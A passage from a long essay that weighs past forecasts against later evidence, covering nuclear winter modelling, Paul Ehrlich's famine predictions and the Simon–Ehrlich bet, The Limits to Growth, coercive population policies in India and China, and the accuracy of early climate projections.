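He is right that the smoke disappeared early. Its lifetime was about 150 days, compared with 250 in the standard model. Yu and colleagues think this was because sunlight and ozone broke down the organic particles that made up 98% of the smoke. Those reactions do not directly destroy soot. Most nuclear winter studies had left out organic particles, assuming they would vanish quickly, but they lasted longer than expected. The smoke's shorter lifetime is therefore weak evidence against the models' treatment of soot, though Toon accepted that a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than predicted.

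The Canadian fires give the theory only limited support. Their smoke contained about 6,000 tonnes of soot, and Robock's scenario for a smaller war assumes more than 800 times as much. The models also predict that the sootier smoke from burning cities would rise to 50 km or more, about twice the height observed in 2017.

The Australian fires of 2019–20 provided another test. The National Academies committee estimated that about 28% of their smoke particles reached the stratosphere, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 55%. Some of the smoke rose above 30 km, but self-lofting may not be the only cause. *Smoke-charged vortex doubles hemispheric aerosol in the middle stratosphere* attributes more than 90% of the smoke above 25 km to a spinning mass of air that carried it upwards.

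Forest fires cannot show how much of a modern city would burn. Concrete towers may collapse and smother their contents, and no one knows what share of the smoke would be soot. The closest cases come from the Second World War. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 km, around the bottom of the stratosphere. At Nagasaki the fire covered only about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima, perhaps because of hills, firebreaks and a shortage of fuel. American bombers burned 69 Japanese cities in 1945. Robock and a colleague searched the temperature records and found no clear cooling, but calculated that the soot's effect would have been too small to detect.

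Landau-Taylor's conclusion is too strong. Observations have confirmed self-lofting. They also suggest that burning oil produces less soot than estimated, and perhaps that the cooling would be shorter than estimated. The amount of soot a burning city would produce remains almost untested.

### Two official reviews

Congress asked for the National Academies study, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, paid for it. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much any particular war would cool the planet. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout. The committee described four cases for future researchers to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads.

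Several of the committee's criticisms apply to the more frightening studies. Many early studies used tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and some assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. Some recent simulations treated the smoke in the stratosphere as pure soot, which makes the simulated smoke rise faster and last longer. But the committee did not endorse the Los Alamos result. It asked for better maps of urban fuel, measurements of smoke from urban fires, and a programme in which different groups run their models on the same cases.

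The United Nations has also begun a review, its first since 1988. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the General Assembly created a panel of 21 experts in December 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and the economy. The panel will report in 2027. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, said in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that the aim was not to be alarmist.

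Masao Tomonaga, one of the panel's deputy chairs and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at its first meeting that he hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. But even in Xia's worst case, with more than 5 billion dead, some people would survive.

### Modelling a danger and campaigning against it

Landau-Taylor blames the models' faults on activist scientists who wanted to frighten world leaders. Sagan did campaign, and so does Robock. In *Earth in Flames* (2025), an announcement of his book with Toon, Robock wrote that he hoped the world would be reminded of the danger of keeping nuclear arsenals. The scientists on the other side have interests too, since Los Alamos designs the weapons, but neither side's motives are evidence of how much fuel there is in Karachi.

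By publicising the most severe results before other groups had tested them, Sagan made later corrections look like a retreat. His Kuwait forecast also gave critics a public failure to cite for decades. But campaigning did not stop the corrections. Thompson and Schneider published theirs within three years, in the magazine Sagan had used to argue for disarmament, and Toon and Robock both co-wrote the study that found that the Canadian smoke disappeared early.

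A modeller's politics can more easily influence the choice of targets, the fuel per person and the share of an arsenal used than the treatment of the physics of sunlight and soot. Robock and Toon chose crowded city centres, while Reisner chose a suburb, and each choice favoured the reported result. A comparison requiring both groups to use the same cities and fuel would therefore be more useful than another study by either group.

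## What did the population and resource warnings predict, and what happened?

In 1983, Paul Ehrlich and his co-authors warned in Science that a nuclear war might end the human race. By then, Ehrlich had been famous for 15 years for forecasting famines in the 1970s. Those famines never came, but people still argue about why he was wrong and how much harm he did.

### The argument of *The Population Bomb*

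Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, estimated that the human population had once taken about a thousand years to double. Later doublings took 200 years and then 80, and at the growth rate of the late 1960s, about 2% a year compounded, the next would take 35. If growth continued at that rate for 900 years, there would be about 100 people on every square yard of the planet, including the sea. Ehrlich called this assumption absurd and used it only to show that growth had to stop, either because people had fewer children or because war, famine and disease killed more of them.

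He blamed the recent speed of population growth on medicine. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the insecticide DDT brought malaria under control after 1946, and the death rate halved in less than a decade, but the birth rate did not fall. More than 40% of people in poor countries were under 15, so he expected an enormous baby boom when they grew up.

Food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958. Ehrlich argued that farmers then began to plough poorer land, and he took falling yields per acre as evidence that the good land was running out. Bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 then wiped out the previous decade's gains in poor countries. In 1966 the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. Ehrlich wrote that America's vast surpluses were long gone, and he thought no other exporter could make up the next shortfall.

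He knew about the new varieties of wheat and rice that people had begun to call the Green Revolution. He wrote that even those closest to it thought it would give "only a decade or two" to stop population growth.

### Forecasts, scenarios and remarks

The first edition opened with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. The revised edition of 1971 changed this to the 1970s and 1980s. Ehrlich gave no probability and attached no conditions. He also forecast a "substantial increase in the world death rate" that nothing could now prevent, and at least ten million starvation deaths each year of the 1970s, mostly of children.

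Another chapter contains three scenarios, one of which ends in nuclear war. Ehrlich told readers that these were possibilities and that none would come true exactly as written. Critics who list the scenarios' details as failed predictions are being unfair, but the book's opening lines were not part of any scenario.

His remarks to journalists and audiences were often more extreme than the book. In 1970 he told Mademoiselle, an American women's magazine, that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death during the next ten years. That same year he said that in 15 years the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. In a speech in Britain in 1971 he said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (2026), an obituary by the historian of science communication Bill Kovarik, attributes the claim about England to the book and omits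 the odds. Because he offered only even odds, England's survival counts less against him than the absence of a famine he had called certain.

Ehrlich's minimum of ten million starvation deaths a year in the 1970s is less dramatic than it looks, because he cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. He included people who died of disease because hunger had weakened them. More than 15 million children under five died each year around 1970, and researchers often attribute nearly half of such deaths partly to poor nutrition, so on his broad count the minimum was not far off. But he also said these deaths would be a "mere handful" compared with those to come, and the number of child deaths fell instead.

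### *Famine 1975!*

Ehrlich drew on an earlier book, *Famine 1975!* (1967), by William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat. The Paddocks argued that by 1975 hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare, so Americans would have to choose whom to feed. They borrowed triage from military surgeons, who treat only the patients who can recover but won't without care. They thought Pakistan should receive food but India, Egypt and Haiti were beyond saving.

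Ehrlich endorsed the proposal. If the American government had adopted it, India would have lost its largest supplier of emergency grain because of a forecast that proved wrong. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, the authorities kept people alive by paying millions of people to build roads and dig wells. There were about 130,000 excess deaths, according to one later estimate.

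Grain prices rose steeply between 1972 and 1974, after poor harvests and large Soviet purchases, and famines killed many people in Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. A reader in 1974 could reasonably have thought the Paddocks were being proved right.

### What happened to food and population

| Ehrlich's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, or in the 1970s and 1980s | Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s and fewer in the 1980s |
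| The world death rate would rise substantially | It fell from about 13 per thousand people in 1968 to about 10 in 1980 and 9 in 1990 |
| Food production in poor countries would fall catastrophically behind population | Food supply there rose from about 2,050 calories per person a day in the mid-1960s to 2,150 in the mid-1970s and 2,450 in the mid-1980s |
| Poor countries showed no sign of moving to lower birth rates | Births per woman there fell from about six in the late 1960s to about four in the early 1980s |
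| At current rates the population would double in 35 years | It went from 3.5 to 7 billion in about 43 years |

Ehrlich's main error was about food. His famine forecast was too high by a factor of about 50, even if "hundreds of millions" means only 200 million. His population forecast was much more accurate. The world's population doubled from 3.5 billion to 7 billion only about eight years later than his doubling time implied, and the second 3.5 billion people ate more on average than the first 3.5 billion had.

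Both parts of the argument failed in Costa Rica. Ehrlich wrote that the country would have twice as many people to feed in 1983 as in 1966 if the 1966 trend continued, and asked how its doctors would keep people alive when there was not enough food. But families became much smaller, the population grew by about 60% rather than doubling, and death rates stayed low.

### Why the famines did not come

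Traditional wheat grows tall, and when it gets a lot of fertiliser, its heads become so heavy that the stalks fall over, ruining much of the crop. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed traditional wheat with short Japanese varieties whose stiff stalks could carry the weight. Breeders in the Philippines produced a short rice, IR8, in 1966. These plants made it worthwhile for farmers to buy fertiliser and pump water, and the world's use of nitrogen fertiliser roughly doubled during the 1970s. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

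Ehrlich wrote in his first edition that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He removed the sentence from the revised edition. By the end of the decade India grew enough grain for its own market in most years, though many Indians were still too poor to buy all they needed.

Farmers around the world got most of the extra food from land they already had. Average crop yields have tripled in six decades, according to Our World in Data (2025). Ehrlich had treated the supply of good land as the limit and underestimated how much more each hectare could grow.

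Birth rates fell too late to explain why there was no mass famine in the 1970s, because fewer births reduce the demand for food only slightly in the first few years. Lower birth rates matter more in explaining the decades that followed. Parents in much of Asia and Latin America chose smaller families as more of their children survived, more girls went to school and contraception became easier to get.

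Ehrlich was also mistaken about what causes famine. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years on either side. Floods had put farm labourers out of work just as food prices soared, so they could not buy the food available. War and government policy caused much of the starvation elsewhere in the 1970s, most of all in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Comparing a country's total harvest with its population will not predict deaths like these.

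### Who said so at the time

Some specialists disagreed with Ehrlich before it was clear whether his predictions would come true. The Danish economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that population growth itself pushes farmers to use land more intensively. Colin Clark, an agricultural economist, calculated in 1967 that the world could feed many times its existing population. John Maddox, the editor of Nature, attacked Ehrlich and other environmentalists in *The Doomsday Syndrome* (1972), and expected Asian countries to soon have more trouble with surplus grain than with famine. Ehrlich mentioned that the good harvest of 1967 had made some people at the US Department of Agriculture more optimistic, but he attributed the harvest mainly to the weather.

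Many other experts shared his fears, however. Kovarik notes that C. P. Snow and the oceanographer Roger Revelle had given similar warnings. In his 1970 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, Borlaug said that the Green Revolution, if fully carried out, could feed people for three decades, but that population growth would defeat it unless births fell. That is longer than Ehrlich's decade or two, but Borlaug too was describing a reprieve. A reader of both men in 1970 had good reason to worry about 2000, but there was a much weaker case for certain famine by 1980, which Ehrlich had stated as fact.

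### Ehrlich's defence

Paul and Anne Ehrlich answered their critics in a 2009 article, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They called the book's scenarios their biggest tactical error, because readers had taken them for predictions. They admitted that the scenarios were "way off", especially in timing, and that they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. But they also said the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic. In 1968 they had not foreseen the damage to the ozone layer, for example, or how serious global warming would become. They noted that hundreds of millions of people were still hungry, and argued that modern farming was using up soil, groundwater and wild species that later generations would need.

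A year earlier Ehrlich had told Publishers Weekly, in *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, that the Green Revolution had been more successful than they expected, so there was more food. In 2015 he told The New York Times that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person.

The complaint about the scenarios is fair, but the rest of the defence mostly replaces the original forecast with another one. Ehrlich said that famine was coming in the 1970s and that nobody could stop it. Farming may well be depleting soil and groundwater, and if so the world could face worse hunger later, but that would not make his forecast correct. If the date of a warning can always be pushed back, the warning can never be proved wrong. People deciding in 1968 whether to send grain to India needed to know when famine would come.

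Some of his opponents also question how much, if at all, he changed his mind. After his death, Breakthrough Journal published a hostile assessment that quotes him as saying in 2023 that he had made mistakes "but no basic ones". According to the assessment, a paper he co-wrote, arguing that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people, came out the week he died.

### The bet

The economist Julian Simon had once worried about population growth, but by 1980 he thought it caused only temporary shortages. He argued that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for new deposits, use less of it or invent a substitute. He also thought that a larger population would have more inventors. He challenged anyone who disagreed to pick any raw materials and bet that their prices would rise faster than inflation.

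Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, the physicists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and would receive it if they cost less.

The world gained 850 million people in the 1980s, and the prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost 57.6% of its value after inflation. HumanProgress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* puts the fall at 36%, which does not match the cheque.

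The terms favoured Ehrlich in that his side could lose no more than $1,000, since prices cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells something he has borrowed and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. They think Simon should have insisted on a basket of as many resources as possible, because a mine closure or a broken cartel can sharply change the price of one metal. Ehrlich would still have lost the bet in that decade with a broader basket.

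In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the Simon–Ehrlich bet over each of the 98 ten-year spans between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 59% of the 25-year spans. The 1980s were among the 15 worst decades for him. Simon was lucky in his starting date, because metal prices had risen during the 1970s and had a long way to fall.

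These results do not show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. A gain of 10.5% in ten years is about 1% a year, during a century in which mining companies increased their output many times over. Averaging percentage gains also exaggerates any upward trend. A price that halves and then doubles ends where it started, but the two changes, −50% and +100%, average +25%. The 98 spans also overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades. Earlier researchers, whom Kiel and colleagues cite, had examined those ten decades and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, and also a bet over the whole century.

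The result of the bet depends heavily on its dates. The investor Jeremy Grantham pointed out that if it had run from 1980 to 2011, when Chinese demand was high, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* extends the series to 2019 but compares prices with wages, so a metal counts as cheaper when workers earn more, even if its price stays the same. This measures what people can afford, which is closer to what Simon cared about, but it is a weaker guide to whether the metal is harder to find.

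Simon's win is therefore weak evidence for his theory. Suppose he had a 60% chance of winning in a typical decade if his theory was right, and a 40% chance if Ehrlich's was. One win should then raise the odds in favour of Simon's theory by half, so someone who started out undecided would be only 60% sure of it. The century-long price record is better evidence, and it shows prices rising and falling without the steady climb that Ehrlich expected.

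In 1995, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, the area of tropical forest and the amount of rice and wheat grown per person. Simon refused, saying this was like answering a prediction about Olympic performances with a bet on the condition of the track. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak found in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead on the measurable trends in the first decade. Simon would have won on his preferred measures of human welfare. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004 and 72.6 in 2018, according to figures from the study that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Truth Serum*. Both sides could have won because they were predicting different things, and forests can shrink while people live longer, at least for several decades.

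### *The Limits to Growth*

Ehrlich relied on simple arithmetic and his own judgement, but a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 for the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, officials and scientists.

The model, World3, follows five quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources, and long-lasting pollution. Each affects the others. Factories make fertiliser and tractors, which raise food production, and better-fed people live longer. Factories also use up resources and release pollution, which shortens lives and damages farmland. Many of these effects take years to appear, so the population can keep growing for decades after the means of supporting it begin to shrink.

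The collapse in the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how people behave, begins with mining. As companies exhaust the best ores, they need more machinery for each tonne of metal. In a simplified version with numbers close to those in World3, every 3 units of capital outside mining produce 1 unit of output a year, society reinvests 35% of its output, and a fourteenth of all capital wears out each year. If mining ties up 5 of 100 units of capital, the other 95 produce about 32 units of output. Society reinvests 11 and loses 7 to wear, so capital grows by 4%. If mining ties up half the capital, society reinvests fewer than 6 units and still loses 7, so industry shrinks. In World3, mining ties up half the capital when about 30% of the original resources remain. Farms then lose their supplies, death rates rise, and the population falls from around the 2030s.

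The modellers also tried doubling the resources. In that run, industry grew for longer and produced so much pollution that food production collapsed anyway. There was no collapse in runs where people stabilised both population and capital early enough.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) mainly concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. The book said its graphs were not exact predictions for any year. The hundred years end in 2072, so it is too early to say, as many people do, that events have refuted the book.

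Critics of *The Limits to Growth* usually quote its table of minerals, which lists 20 years of oil and 9 of gold. The modellers calculated how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last *s* years at present use and use grows at a rate *r*, they last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* years. Oil reserves in 1970 would have lasted 31 years at constant use, but only 20 if use grew by 3.9% a year. The next column assumed five times as much oil and gave 50 years, but critics usually leave that figure out. Companies did keep finding more oil, as the modellers had allowed for.

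### What the economists objected to

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, published *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* in 1973. The paper criticized an earlier model by the engineer Jay Forrester, from which the Meadows group had developed World3. Nordhaus objected that none of the model's relationships came from actual data, and that its link between living standards and population growth did not match real countries. The model also had no continuing technical progress, and no prices to make people switch materials when one became scarce. When he added such features, the collapse could disappear. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had taken individual relationships out of context.

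A team at the University of Sussex examined World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973) and found that modest yearly improvements in finding resources, growing food and controlling pollution would, if they continued, postpone the collapse indefinitely. Christopher Freeman, one of the team's leaders, called the model "Malthus with a computer", after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food.

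The Meadows group thought the Sussex team had assumed its answer by letting technology improve for ever at little cost and without delay. The Meadows group could equally be said to have assumed the opposite answer, because if every improvement works once and then stops while demand keeps growing exponentially, demand will always outgrow the improvements. The dispute depends on whether technical progress can continue as long as growth does, and neither computer model could settle that, because both sides had built their views on it into the equations.

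### Do later data support World3?

In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared the book's runs with 30 years of data and found that the standard run fitted better than those with a great deal of new technology or deliberate stabilisation. Gaya Herrington (2021) used data up to about 2019 and four scenarios from a later version of World3. The two that fitted best were one in which resources are twice as large and pollution causes a collapse, and one in which very rapid technical progress leads to a milder decline. She noted that the scenarios had only just begun to diverge, so the data were not yet enough to tell which was more accurate.

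Arjuna Nebel and others (2023) adjusted the model's parameters until its curves matched recent data as closely as possible. The revised model still showed a collapse, but the peaks before it were somewhat higher and came a few years later. Their method could not test whether the equations were right, because they changed only the numbers in the equations and kept the structure that produces the collapse.

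A curve can fit for decades and then fail completely. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and two students published a formula in Science for the world's population. It divides 179 billion by the number of years remaining until late 2026, raised to the power 0.99. As that number approaches zero, the population approaches infinity, with the date set at Friday 13 November 2026. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern, who has gone through von Foerster's papers, still finds it hard to say how far von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, was joking.

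For 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion people, and the actual figure was 5.3 billion. Few serious forecasts are that accurate after 30 years. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, more than three times the actual number. Anyone judging the formula only by its fit in 1990 would have trusted it shortly before it failed.

World3 has the same difficulty, because its runs differ most after the data end. In Turner's reading of the standard run, industrial output per person falls from about 2015. But world manufacturing output per person was higher in 2023 than in 2015, so the run's timing is wrong by at least most of a decade. A collapse later this century remains possible, but the good fit up to 2000 is little evidence for it, because a model without a collapse could have matched those years too.

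### Sterilisation in India and China

Ehrlich wanted population control in America "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". After an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to adopt the policy and should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

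In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay promoted sterilisation, and officials set quotas for teachers, policemen and local administrators. Some withheld salaries from staff who brought in too few people. Officials also sometimes required people to be sterilised to get ration cards (Demsas, 2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*). Some villagers fled into the fields to avoid the police. Doctors performed more than 8 million sterilisations in 1976 and 1977, and an official inquiry recorded more than 1,700 deaths. Gandhi lost the next election, partly because of the sterilisation campaign.

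*Fatal Misconception* (2008), by the historian Matthew Connelly, traces such policies to a network of foundations, aid agencies and UN bodies that had begun work long before 1968, and to Indian officials who had their own fears about the poor having too many children. President Lyndon Johnson used food aid to press India on family planning during the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966. Robert McNamara, then head of the World Bank, praised India's progress on population during a visit in November 1976, when the coercion was at its worst.

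Ehrlich's book therefore did not start the Indian programme. But he defended compulsion to millions of readers, and Connelly's history suggests how a forecast of certain famine helped the people in charge justify it. Forcing a man to have an operation could look like mercy if hundreds of millions were about to die. Connelly's main criticism is more general. He thinks the movement went wrong when its leaders decided they knew what was good for other people's families better than those people did.

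In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh links China's one-child policy to population models in the spirit of *The Limits to Growth*. In 1978, Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, met a Dutch mathematician who had worked on such models. Back home, Song calculated that China could have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children each. Greenhalgh argues that his graphs helped convince the leadership that one child per couple was the only scientific choice. Breakthrough Journal asserts that Ehrlich inspired the policy, but gives no evidence.

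Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai disputed this in 2015. They pointed out that China's leaders had been pressing couples to have fewer children since the early 1970s, often by force. They also noted that senior politicians wanted a stricter limit before Song became influential. Births per woman had fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, before the policy began. Chinese doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone.

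Western warnings probably gave Chinese officials scientific language and some respectability for a policy many of them already favoured. Foreign approval continued after the abuses were known. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme.

Connelly also doubts that coercion achieved much. Fertility fell steeply in Brazil, which had no such programme, and the economist Lant Pritchett estimated in 1994 that the number of children women wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. If that is right, governments did great harm to speed up a change already under way.

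### The tribute in PNAS

On 18 November 2026, eight months after Ehrlich's death, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published a tribute to him. The journal promoted it on social media on 27 November, and angry replies followed. Bolt (2026) collected many of them in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, written for the conservative site Townhall.

Demsas made the fuller case on 3 December. She writes that the tribute calls Ehrlich a visionary but is mostly about butterflies, which he studied for much of his career. It gives one paragraph to *The Population Bomb*, which sold 3 million copies, and puts the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She thinks a journal that calls a man a visionary should explain what his vision was, including the helicopters. PNAS has published similar tributes to Stephen Hawking and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman,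 and she points out that other researchers have since confirmed important parts of their work.

Her headline goes too far. Ehrlich helped found the study of coevolution, how species such as butterflies and the plants they eat shape each other's evolution, and he was roughly right about how many people there would be. But the quotation marks in PNAS are hard to defend, because the predictions did fail. In March, the geographer Danny Dorling had acknowledged both the science and the harm in one paragraph of his *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), calling Ehrlich one of the century's most influential scientists and writing that his overemphasis on population growth had "also influenced oppressive policies".

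## How accurate were early global warming projections, and did scientists predict an ice age?

In 2009 the Ehrlichs admitted that in 1968 they had not foreseen how serious global warming would become. Since 1970 other scientists have published projections of warming precise enough to check against measured temperatures, and most proved about right. Few scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age, though sceptics often say they did.

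### Two ways to be wrong

A warming projection can be wrong because it gets the physics wrong or because it assumes the wrong path for emissions. Emissions depend on decisions that no one can predict from physics, such as how many power stations China will build.

Researchers separate the two errors using radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, airborne particles or the sun. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre.

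Suppose a modeller assumes that forcing will rise by 1.2 watts per square metre over 30 years, and projects 0.6°C of warming. Forcing then rises by only 0.9 watts, and the planet warms by 0.45°C. The projection was too high by a third, but the physics was right, because each extra watt brought half a degree of warming in both the model and the real world. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so if carbon dioxide rises steadily, the same ratio gives about 1.85°C of warming around the time it doubles. The planet would go on warming for centuries as the deep ocean slowly warmed.

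Because the oceans respond slowly, the ratio is a fair test only when forcing rises at a roughly steady rate. It can be misleading if forcing jumps or levels off.

### Seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added three from the first reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right* dates the 17 projections to between 1970 and 2007, but the latest is from 2001. The researchers scored a 2007 IPCC projection separately because ten years of data were too few to reveal much.

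The researchers compared each projection with five temperature records, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between them included zero. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little. One of the four was by William Nordhaus, the economist who had attacked the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. When the researchers compared warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 were consistent.

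The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the correction helped. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 on both tests, because the correction raised some scores and lowered others. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. He overestimated the planet's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing, and the two errors cancelled in the temperature projection. Several other 1970s models were right partly by luck, since they left out both the heat the oceans absorb and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

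Nobody knows the real forcing exactly, either. Gavin Schmidt (2019) attributes most of the uncertainty to particles in the air in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, a blog post about the study he co-wrote. A wide margin of uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to pass. The 17 projections are also not independent trials, because five of them come from two papers by the same NASA group.

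The early projections are still impressive, because temperature measurements in 1970 showed about three decades of cooling, and anyone who extended that trend would have predicted more. The climate modellers correctly predicted a change of direction, whereas World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, matched later data for decades mostly by continuing rises that had already begun. Projections from the 1990s were easier to get right, since the warming was well under way by then.

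The IPCC used some of these comparisons in its Sixth Assessment Report. Its chart, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, extends the temperature data to 2020. Neither evaluation covers rainfall, storms or harvests, and a model can project the average temperature accurately but still be wrong about those.

### Hansen's scenarios of 1988

The most famous of the 17 projections are three by James Hansen, then NASA's leading climate scientist. In June 1988 he told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. A paper he published that summer projected the warming that would follow from each of three emissions scenarios. He called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

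| Scenario | What Hansen assumed | Forcing compared with reality, to 2017 | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emissions keep growing, by about 1.5% a year for carbon dioxide | Rose 97% faster | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Emissions stay near their level at the time | Rose 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Drastic cuts by 2000 | Roughly flat after 2000, while real forcing kept rising | 0.66 | 0.28 |

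Hansen's Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and its rise in forcing was 27% larger than the real one. His model therefore warmed about 21% more for each unit of forcing than the planet did (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). On this rough calculation, the assumptions about emissions explain a little over half of the overestimate.

Hansen was close on carbon dioxide in both scenarios A and B. He overestimated methane and halocarbons, the family of gases that includes chlorofluorocarbons, which governments had agreed to restrict the year before.

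After correcting for forcing, Hausfather and colleagues count Scenario B as consistent with observations, because the remaining 21% gap is within the margin of uncertainty. Part of that gap comes from a difference in how temperature is measured. The models give air temperature everywhere, but the records use water temperature at sea, which rises more slowly, so the models' trends look about 7% too high. The rest probably reflects a real fault in the model. The climate scientist John Christy, a critic of the models who is quoted in Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, concluded that Hansen's model was "considerably more sensitive" to greenhouse gases than the real atmosphere. He was right about the direction of the error. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, the model would eventually warm by 4.2°C if carbon dioxide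 doubled, while the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C.

Scenario C came closest on temperature, even though it assumed drastic emissions cuts that nobody made. Comparing temperatures alone would therefore make it look like the best scenario.

### Arguments over the score

Ten years after Hansen's testimony, the climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that the forecast had been an "astounding failure". Skeptical Science reports that he had removed two of Hansen's three scenarios from the graph and showed only Scenario A. By contrast, the Associated Press (2018) wrote on the testimony's thirtieth anniversary that the hotter world Hansen envisioned had "pretty much come true so far, more or less". That is a fair description of the physics but a generous one of the temperature projection, which was 50% higher than the actual warming.

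McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, object that 2017 is a misleading year for the comparison. Hansen's Scenario B included a hypothetical volcanic eruption in 2015, which cooled the projection just as a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, heated the real world. Comparing the two in 2017 therefore makes the scenario look more accurate than it was. This objection applies most to comparisons of single years. Hausfather's team compared trends over the whole period, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and still found Scenario B 54% too warm.

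Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long written about climate forecasts, commented under Schmidt's post that the study had confirmed the obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He also reposted his 2008 complaint that the real record lay outside all three scenarios. By 2017 it lay between two of them, with more warming than in Scenario C and less than in Scenario B.

His other complaint is harder to answer. He wrote that the IPCC's projections of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 disagreed with one another, so it was laughable to claim that all of them were right. They can all pass a test with wide enough margins, but we can't use such a test to pick the best one. The score of 14 out of 17 is good evidence that the models were roughly right about how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases, but it does little to settle whether doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause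 2.5°C or 4°C of warming.

### Exxon, sea level and the recent heat

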